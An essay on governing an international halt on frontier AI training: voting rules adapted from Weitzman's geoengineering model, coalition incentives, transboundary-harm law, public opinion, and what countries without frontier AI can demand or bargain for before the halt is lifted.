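*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (2015), applies a similar formula to solar geoengineering, which the billionaire in Stephenson's novel uses to cool the planet. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere might cost about eight billion dollars a year, so a country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone if nobody stopped it. Weitzman calls this a free-driver problem, because the country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature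 for everyone. It is the opposite of the free-rider problem in cutting emissions, where countries leave the work to others.

Training frontier AI is expensive, and few countries could do it. But among those that could, the one willing to accept the most danger sets the level for everyone, much as in Weitzman's model.

In the model, each person has a preferred amount of geoengineering and loses λ for every unit above it and 1 − λ for every unit below it. So λ is the loss from one unit too much divided by the combined loss from one unit too much and one unit too little, which is the same form as l/(g + l). Weitzman proved that the total loss is smallest if raising the level takes a share λ of the votes and lowering it takes 1 − λ. He somewhat arbitrarily treated overdoing geoengineering as three times as bad as underdoing it, so a three-quarters majority could raise the level and a quarter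 of the votes could lower it. He added that a more cautious person might prefer a four-fifths majority for raising it.

The rule could also set a limit on AI training. Suppose the world consists of five equally large groups, which prefer limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶, 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP, and that each tenfold step counts as one unit.

| Present limit (FLOP) | Want it higher | Want it lower | Total loss if λ = 3/4 |
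|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80% | 0% | 2.50 |
| 10²⁵ | 60% | 20% | 2.25 |
| 10²⁶ | 40% | 40% | 3.00 |
| 10²⁷ | 20% | 60% | 4.75 |
| 10²⁸ | 0% | 80% | 7.50 |

Without an agreement, the last group trains at 10²⁸ and everyone else lives with the result. A simple majority would settle on 10²⁶. Under Weitzman's rule, the limit rises from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, because 80% want it higher, and stops there, because only 60% want to go further. The 20% who want to return to 10²⁴ are too few to lower it.

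Weitzman would distribute votes by population. If raising the limit took 80% of the votes, the governments of Africa, with about 19% of the world's people, would need one more country, such as Brazil, to block an increase. The United States, with 4%, could not block one alone. It could still keep its own companies below the old limit, but it could not make China do the same.

The rule also lets a minority lower the limit, a power that is less familiar but perhaps more useful. If an accident revealed a new danger, a quarter of the votes could tighten the halt without waiting for the states that profit from a higher limit. This power is less useful once a disaster has begun, because no vote can recall an AI system that has escaped human control. A world that regretted blocking sunlight to cool the planet could stop, and the cooling would probably fade quickly, as it did within a year or two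 of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. This difference is a reason to require a larger majority to raise the limit for AI than for geoengineering.

Weitzman calls his assumptions very strong. Everyone in the model has the same λ, and losses grow linearly, whereas the losses from AI might be trivial up to some unknown limit and total beyond it. The model also assumes that the citizens of each country agree with one another. If they were divided, it would matter whether their government cast all their votes together.

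He also admits that he has no good answer to why states would join. He suggests that they fix λ at a convention held before geoengineering becomes a real threat, when each state is less sure what it will want. It is late for that in AI, since the United States and China already know they are ahead. He thinks it might be slightly easier for states to agree on geoengineering than on emissions, because they would not first have to divide up a large bill. A halt lacks that advantage, because the companies that stop training bear most of the financial loss.

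### Coalitions that gain by excluding others

Weitzman gives everyone a vote. *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation* (Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz, 2013) instead models regions that choose their partners. The regions play a "global thermostat setting game", with the effects of geoengineering on each region taken from climate simulations. Ricke and her colleagues found that a coalition does best if it is as small as possible while still powerful enough to act, because each extra member might move the thermostat away from the setting the others prefer.

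Kate Ricke told a reader on a geoengineering mailing list that a coalition in the model needs more than half of the world's power, which the modellers measured in several ways, and that deployment costs nothing. By the reader's count, the winning coalition had seven members, including South Asia, if power meant population, and six, without South Asia, if it meant economic output. Compared with a coalition open to everyone, the population-based coalition reduced South Asia's damage by a further 3% of what it would suffer from climate change without geoengineering, while the output-based one increased it by 6% of that amount.

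These differences are modest, and Ricke cautioned against relying on any one model's regional results. She thought population was a fairer measure of power than output, but not a more realistic one. She said the paper ends with a qualified preference for including everyone, partly because regions that exclude others may need their cooperation on trade and security.

Emissions create the opposite incentive. A country that cuts its emissions wants every other country to join, because each new member makes some of the cuts. A halt creates both incentives at different times. While it is in force, the members want every country to join, since an outsider could train a dangerous system. When the members consider lifting it, those who want a higher limit have a reason to keep cautious countries out of the decision. In the example with five groups, suppose the two boldest hold more than half of the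 world's computing power. By themselves they would choose a limit between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸, and every group they admitted would lower it. The states that run a halt may therefore want the rest of the world to be bound by it without having a vote on lifting it. The council of two in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give them roughly that arrangement.

Leaving countries out works only if they cannot undermine the result. Finus and Furini (2022) analyse whether members of a climate agreement can avoid geoengineering by outsiders, and find that under some conditions the threat of it can hold a large agreement together. Outsiders have less power over AI, because many countries could afford to cool the planet but few could threaten to train a frontier system of their own. The two leading states would therefore find it easier to leave the others out.

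### Which public has to agree

The 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which tens of thousands of people signed, requires both a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" before the prohibition ends. This sounds more democratic than a council of two. Either scientists or the public could keep the prohibition in place by withholding agreement. Requiring both is sensible, because scientists would be agreeing on how large the risk is, and the public on whether to accept it.

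But the condition doesn't specify which public must agree, how large a majority counts as strong support, or who would measure it. An American politician might take the public to mean Americans, but it could also mean the citizens of the states that sign a treaty, or all of humanity. Suppose that 70% of Americans, 60% of Chinese and 40% of everyone else wanted the prohibition lifted. In the two frontier states combined, 62% would be in favour, which their governments could fairly call strong support, but only 45% would be in favour worldwide.

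A short public statement can leave "the public" undefined, and doing so probably gained this one signatures. A treaty would have to define the term, because otherwise the governments that wanted to lift the halt would choose the definition that suited them. The widest definition best fits the reason for requiring public agreement, which is that the people who would bear the risk should have to agree to it.

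### What opinion surveys can settle

Because most available surveys ask about AI in general, they only partly support the assumption, common among supporters of a worldwide vote, that such a vote would favour caution. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, but only 16% of South Koreans were.

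People in some very populous countries are also optimistic about AI. When the polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2024, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos conducts these surveys online, so its respondents in China and Indonesia are richer, better educated and more urban than the general population. Even so, a global vote that counted everyone equally might be less cautious than one confined to the West.

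However, liking AI products is different from wanting to lift a halt. A shopkeeper in Jakarta can love a translation app, which he could keep under most proposed halts, and still not want anyone to build a machine that might escape human control. Conversely, an American who is nervous about AI might want the halt lifted because she is more nervous about China.

Questions about superintelligence itself are more informative, but pollsters have asked them in few places. The Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organisation behind the Superintelligence Statement, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025. It reported that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none at all, and that 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. A campaigner's poll deserves some suspicion, but the wording alone would not easily explain so wide a gap. Finke finds public support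 for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, which have about 5% of the world's population, but describes the data for most countries as sparse.

The Ipsos figures allow a limited test of whether an equal vote would protect people who are cautious about AI. If everyone who sees more benefits than drawbacks in AI products voted to lift a halt, which surely overstates support for lifting it, the average vote to lift across the 32 countries would be 55%. That is enough for a simple majority but far below three-quarters. Only China and Indonesia would reach 80%. So if these respondents were typical, an equal vote would protect the cautious only if lifting a halt required a large majority.

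## What states without frontier AI can demand

The United States and China may refuse a worldwide vote on lifting a halt, especially one that requires a large majority. Other countries can also make smaller demands, some of which have a firmer basis in existing law. The table ranks eight demands from weakest to strongest.

| Demand | Could it delay lifting? | Could it stop lifting? |
|---|---|---|
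| Information about planned training and its risks | No | No |
| Notice and consultation | By some months | No |
| Published reasons | Slightly | No |
| Seats on the technical body | Slightly | No |
| Access to safe AI | No | No |
| Independent review | Yes | Only if its findings are binding |
| A vote on lifting | Yes | With enough allies |
| A veto | Yes | Yes, alone |

Access to safe AI gives other countries no control over the halt. It ranks above the first four demands because the frontier states would have to give up more to grant it.

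### Information, notice and consultation

A government that learns of a dangerous project after it has started cannot object in time. International law has dealt with this problem before, mostly in disputes over pollution and rivers. In 1941, the Trail Smelter tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that had damaged farms and forests in the United States. States now accept a general duty to prevent activities on their territory from causing significant harm in other countries.

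In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, adopted nineteen articles that spell out this duty. *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, published by the Centre for International Law, covers activities with a low probability of disastrous harm or a high probability of significant harm, even if the countries don't share a border. A government must assess the risk before it authorises such an activity. If it finds a risk of significant harm abroad, it must notify the countries likely to suffer, send them the information behind its assessment, and wait up to six months for their response before it decides. It must consult them if they ask, and it must inform the public at risk and find out their views.

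Suppose the United States and China want to raise the limit on training from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. If these rules applied, each would have to send Nigeria its assessment and wait. If they sent nothing, Nigeria could explain in writing why it thought it was in danger and ask for consultations. During the consultations, it could also ask them, where appropriate, to suspend the work for a reasonable period. If the governments had not agreed after six months on how to settle a dispute about the rules, Nigeria could insist on a fact-finding commission with a neutral chair.

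But if the consultations failed, the two powers could go ahead, provided they took Nigeria's interests into account. The International Law Commission (2001) says in its commentary that consultation must not be a mere formality, but that it does not give the other country a veto.

The commentary cites an arbitration over a lake in the Pyrenees, *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957). France wanted to dam the lake and divert its water to generate electricity. The water naturally flowed into a river that Spanish farmers used for irrigation, and Spain claimed France needed its agreement. The tribunal disagreed, because such a rule would let one state stop another from exercising authority over its own territory. But France had to consider every Spanish interest at stake, including those that were not legal rights, and make a genuine effort to reconcile them with its own.

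Spain gained a lot from being consulted. France at first offered only compensation, then agreed to return some of the diverted water, and in 1954 agreed to return all of it. It later guaranteed a minimum of 20 million cubic metres and offered to time the flow to suit Spanish irrigation. Spain rejected the last offer because it objected to any diversion.

This award is weak authority for a halt that other countries cannot block, though an American official could cite it for that purpose. The tribunal had already found that the French scheme would not alter the river as it reached Spain, so it did not need to decide whether a state may seriously harm its neighbour after consulting it. Its refusal to give Spain a veto is therefore little guide to whether Spain should have one over a project that might kill all its people. Under the 2001 articles, the duty to prevent harm, or at least to minimise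 the risk of it, also continues after consultations fail.

Frontier states can best resist a demand for information by citing the need for secrecy. The articles let a state withhold information vital to its national security or its companies' trade secrets, though it must still share as much as it can. With AI, this exception could cover nearly everything. A detailed account of how a system became dangerous could also help someone build another. One compromise would be to show the full assessment to cleared experts from several countries and publish its conclusions. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the Executive Council share sensitive information with parties of its choice, so states without frontier AI would partly be demanding a right to information that the Council could otherwise choose not to share with them.

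### Whether the law covers AI

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change that made the duty to prevent harm more useful to countries far from the source of the harm. The Court unanimously held that the duty applies to the climate, rejecting some states' argument that it did not because the harm is global and builds up from many sources. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. The Court added that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate emissions by private companies. Both points would help a country complaining about AI, since the danger is worldwide and private companies do most of the training.

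No international court has ruled on whether the duty covers training an AI system. One difficulty is that the Court's opinion concerns harm to the environment, and an AI system that shut down hospitals would kill people without polluting anything. The Commission's articles do cover harm to people and property, but they are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*).

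The articles also apply only to harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences". The International Law Commission says this excludes harm from economic policy and harm that depends on a later policy decision. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk that the stockpile will explode but not the risk that its owner will start a war.

On this reasoning, the articles would not cover mass unemployment caused by AI or a government's decision to use an AI system in a war. A system that escaped its developers' control and wrecked power stations abroad would be more like the exploding stockpile, because nobody would have decided to use it that way. But a lawyer for the frontier states could reply, perhaps successfully, that explosives are dangerous because of what they are made of, while a program does damage by sending instructions to other machines.

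States also disagree about whether the danger is real. The Commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a government's sincere belief that its companies' systems are safe does not release it from its duties. This standard is sensible, but well-informed people give very different estimates of the risk from AI. The Commission also cites the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A court would have to extend that principle to dangers that are not environmental.

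The articles cover only activities that international law does not already prohibit, so they would matter most when a halt was about to end. During a halt, the treaty would forbid its parties to train above the limit. Once the parties planned to allow such training again, the duties to assess, notify and consult could apply.

Enforcing those duties would be hard, since neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general. But the General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion, and no state has a veto there. Small island states led the request for the climate opinion, which Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes as non-binding but authoritative. The Court delivered it about 28 months after the Assembly's request in March 2023, so countries that want a similar opinion on AI should seek it before a halt or early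 in one.

### Published reasons and seats on the technical body

Before lifting a halt, the deciding states could publish their reasons for thinking that lifting it is safe and answer the main objections. People who impose a danger on others owe them at least an explanation, and outsiders may spot a mistake that the governments missed. The frontier states can leave out technical details to protect secrets, but secrecy doesn't justify saying nothing. A more serious weakness is that a government can publish bad reasons and act on them anyway.

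Other countries also need experts who can tell whether the reasons are good. Seats on the technical body that would inspect data centres and assess new training methods would let some of those experts see the evidence before anyone summarised it. Their presence would also make it harder for American and Chinese officials to overlook the same problem if both governments wanted the halt to end.

The inspection body could recruit on merit, limit the share of staff from any one country, and let a state object to a particular inspector, as states already can with nuclear inspectors. These rules would help answer the frontier states' objections that an inspector may take secrets home and that competence matters more than nationality. Those objections would be reasonable if each country could send whomever it liked. None of this would give other countries power to decide how much risk is acceptable.

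The United Nations offers something similar, without the inspections. A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 allows no more than two of the forty members of the UN's scientific panel to share a nationality, and requires one of its two co-chairs to come from a developing country. The resolution also scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every UN member may speak, for July 2026 in Geneva. These arrangements give countries without frontier AI a share of the panel's seats and a place to speak, but the panel has no access to companies' training runs and the Dialogue cannot delay them.

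The right to speak in Geneva is also worth little to a ministry that cannot afford to send anyone. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, proposes funding for officials and researchers from developing countries to take part in the Dialogue and other technical bodies. He cites a 2024 UN count, in which 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the major international AI governance initiatives.

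### Access to safe AI

Stauffacher's main proposal is a single bargain that combines limits on extreme risks with access to AI. Binding rules would cover only loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. In return, countries without frontier AI would get help adapting open models to their own languages and needs, shared regional computing centres, and new open models built as public goods. He expects most countries to reject binding rules that look like an attempt by the leading AI countries to stop others from catching up. He also warns that many governments in the Global South think the nuclear powers never delivered the peaceful technology promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so access to AI must come early and with funding.

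States without frontier AI can argue that they should get access to existing models as compensation, since a halt burdens countries that did little to create the danger. The frontier states can reply that private companies own the models and that some are too dangerous to share. But they could still help people use models that anyone can already download.

Shared computing could fit within a strict halt fairly cheaply. The draft by Scher and colleagues would permit training runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP. At half their maximum speed, 1,000 H100 chips could complete a run of that size in about 23 days. The chips would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, plus the cost of buildings, power and staff. Inspectors could monitor a shared centre like any other.

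New open models are harder to reconcile with a halt. Stauffacher points to Apertus, a fully open model developed by Swiss public institutions. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb, each token takes about six operations per weight, so training took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the draft's limit. Under that halt, people could keep using Apertus, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale. Stauffacher's own rules would apply only to systems above 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that had also demonstrated exceptional abilities. Governments that want both a strict halt and better open models would have to decide which matters more.

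He wants the UN scientific panel to review the threshold regularly. This would take an important decision partly out of the frontier states' hands. But the panel's reports are not allowed to prescribe policy, so at present the panel could give evidence about the threshold but not set it.

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) urges these countries to seek influence over how AI develops, but does not ask for a vote or a veto. It argues that advanced AI could hit poorer countries especially hard, for example by automating the work they export or making their armed conflicts deadlier, and that a misaligned system could cause mass death anywhere. Domestic regulation would offer limited protection, because people can reach foreign AI services online even where their government blocks them. The paper recommends that governments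 appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, write its risks into national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western countries.

A country's demand for access to AI can conflict with its demand for a say in the halt. A poor country might give up its say in return for subsidised computing, and its people would still face the same danger. Frontier states could also threaten to withdraw the subsidy when they wanted support for lifting the halt. A treaty could reduce this problem by fixing the payments in advance and forbidding donors to make them depend on how a country votes.

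### Independent review

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the political philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose a standard for international institutions that is stricter than state consent but less demanding than global democracy. They argue that consent alone is too weak a test, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states may have little choice. They also think requiring global democracy is unrealistic. Under their standard, an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states and must meet three further conditions: it must not commit serious injustices, it must do better than the feasible alternatives, and it must follow its own rules and pursue its stated aims. People outside the institution also need enough reliable information to judge whether it meets these conditions, and a way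 to challenge its goals and its terms of accountability.

A council of the United States and China might meet some of this standard. It would not need a worldwide vote, and even a clumsy council could be a great improvement on an unrestrained race. Democracies other than the United States would have no vote in the council, but they could show continuing consent by staying in the treaty if leaving were a realistic option. Leaving would be much less realistic if departing states faced sanctions and had to give up their chips.

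The council does worst at giving outsiders information and letting them challenge its decisions. Its two members would decide what to show others and whether to accept criticism, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the council was keeping its promises. A council could also fail the test of doing better than the alternatives if its members refused to consider a broader one that would work about as well.

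Independent review would fix much of this. Before the limit rose, reviewers independent of both powers would examine the evidence and publish a judgement on whether the conditions for raising it had been met. In a weak version, the council could overrule the reviewers after answering their objections. In a stronger version, a negative finding would delay the decision for a year.

The frontier states can fairly object that reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a council's decision to lift the halt has a 15% chance of being premature, and reviewers would catch 60% of premature decisions but wrongly delay 20% of sound ones. Review would then have a 9% chance of stopping a premature decision and a 17% chance of delaying a sound one, so the total chance of delay would be 26%. At the earlier upper estimate, a year's delay leads to the deaths of about 0.75% of the people now alive, so the expected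 loss from review is 0.26 × 0.75%, or about 0.2%. If only existing people count and the extra year makes it safe to lift a halt that would have been lifted prematurely, review is worthwhile when lifting prematurely carries more than about a 2% chance of extinction.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the reviewers must be good at catching the council's mistakes. Reviewers who relied on the same companies' tests as the council would catch far fewer mistakes, while still causing delays. The reviewers would therefore need their own access to the AI systems and enough money to test them.

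### A vote or a veto

Independent review still leaves the final decision with the two powers. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. In *Legitimate International Institutions* (2010), he applies this idea to international relations and worries that strong states can dominate weak ones. He wants states that represent their people to share control of international institutions on equal terms, and he suggests that weaker states protect themselves by acting together.

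By this standard, a council of two fails even if it decides wisely, because everyone else's safety depends on its goodwill. Sharing information and publishing its reasons would make its power easier to monitor but would not remove it. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit suggests asking whether people can regard an unwelcome decision as tough luck or must see it as the work of somebody else's will. A Nigerian who lost a fair worldwide vote on lifting the halt could perhaps call it tough luck, even if she thought the decision disastrous, but she could not if the United States and China had decided without her country.

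Thomas Christiano bases equal votes on people's equal standing, but he puts more weight on how states reach agreement when judging treaties. In *Democratic Legitimacy and International Institutions* (2010), he argues that agreements can be legitimate if states represent their people and negotiate under fair conditions. A council of two powers could pass this test if other countries had freely chosen to let it decide, but not if they had accepted it only because those powers would otherwise have punished them or left them exposed to an unrestrained race.

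Christiano also thinks states have less freedom to refuse when cooperation is necessary to prevent a global catastrophe. A state that stays out should have a good reason, such as an unfair share of the burden. This requirement would stop a small country from holding up a halt to win a trade deal. But it should also apply to the United States and China, which would lack a good reason if they refused a fair voting rule merely because they could.

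The frontier states can object that other governments might sell their votes or keep the halt in place out of envy. A secret ballot would make votes harder to buy because buyers could not check how a government had voted, but neither could its own citizens. The risk of a permanent ban is easier to reduce. The majority required to lift the halt could start at 80% and fall by five percentage points a year after a proposal first failed, to a minimum of 60%. A cautious minority could then insist on four more years of research, but a group of less than 40% could not keep the halt in place indefinitely.

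A veto for every state is the hardest demand to defend. It follows from a strict reading of the right not to have others impose risks on you, but the tribunal's worry about Spain is much stronger with 193 countries. Suppose each had an independent 1% chance of refusing for reasons unrelated to safety. The chance that at least one would refuse is then 1 − 0.99¹⁹³, or about 86%, so most proposals would fail even if lifting the halt were perfectly safe. One government could also keep a medicine from the whole world. Allowing a large group of states to block lifting together would protect people from the two powers without letting any single government decide for everyone else.

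### What they can bargain with

To get a vote on a halt, countries without frontier AI need something the frontier states want as well as a good argument. What they have to offer differs greatly from one country to another.

Among states without frontier AI, the suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment have the most bargaining power, but it depends on timing. AI companies need fewer new chips during a halt, so a threat to withhold them does little damage. When the halt is relaxed, the companies will probably want many more, and the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea could refuse to export chips or equipment until independent reviewers had approved the change. This would not stop a company from using chips it already owned, and all three countries depend on American protection. Still, making exports conditional on a safety review would be easier to defend in Washington than joining a hostile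 bloc.

Countries that host data centres have less power. They could forbid large training runs on their territory, but a company could move the work home if it had enough chips and electricity there. Hosting also brings dangers. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. The attacks were justified, according to the same report, on the grounds that the data centres supported one side's military operations. A host could reasonably demand to know what foreign companies were training on its territory and to inspect the facilities itself.

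Almost every country can admit or refuse inspectors, though today a refusal from a country with few chips would matter little. If training methods keep improving, smaller collections of chips will become dangerous, and the halt will need the cooperation of more governments. Countries that are weak now should therefore ask for a fixed date to renegotiate their rights, when their cooperation may matter more.

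A single country that refuses to join the halt will have little effect and has reason to give in if threatened with sanctions, but a group can do better. Suppose each country outside the halt adds an independent 0.1% yearly chance of a dangerous hidden project. The frontier states would hardly change the treaty to remove one such risk, but sixty countries together would create a chance of nearly 6% a year. These countries could agree to ratify only together, once the treaty gave them consultation rights, independent review and a share of the vote on lifting the halt. The frontier states would try to break up the group with private offers, so its members would need to agree early on what they would accept.

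The threat to stay out is also morally flawed, because a country that refused inspections to win a vote would increase the danger to its own people and everyone else, which is what it accuses the frontier states of doing. Other countries can threaten to stop selling chips or hosting training runs without putting anyone's life at risk, since doing so would make a dangerous system harder to build.
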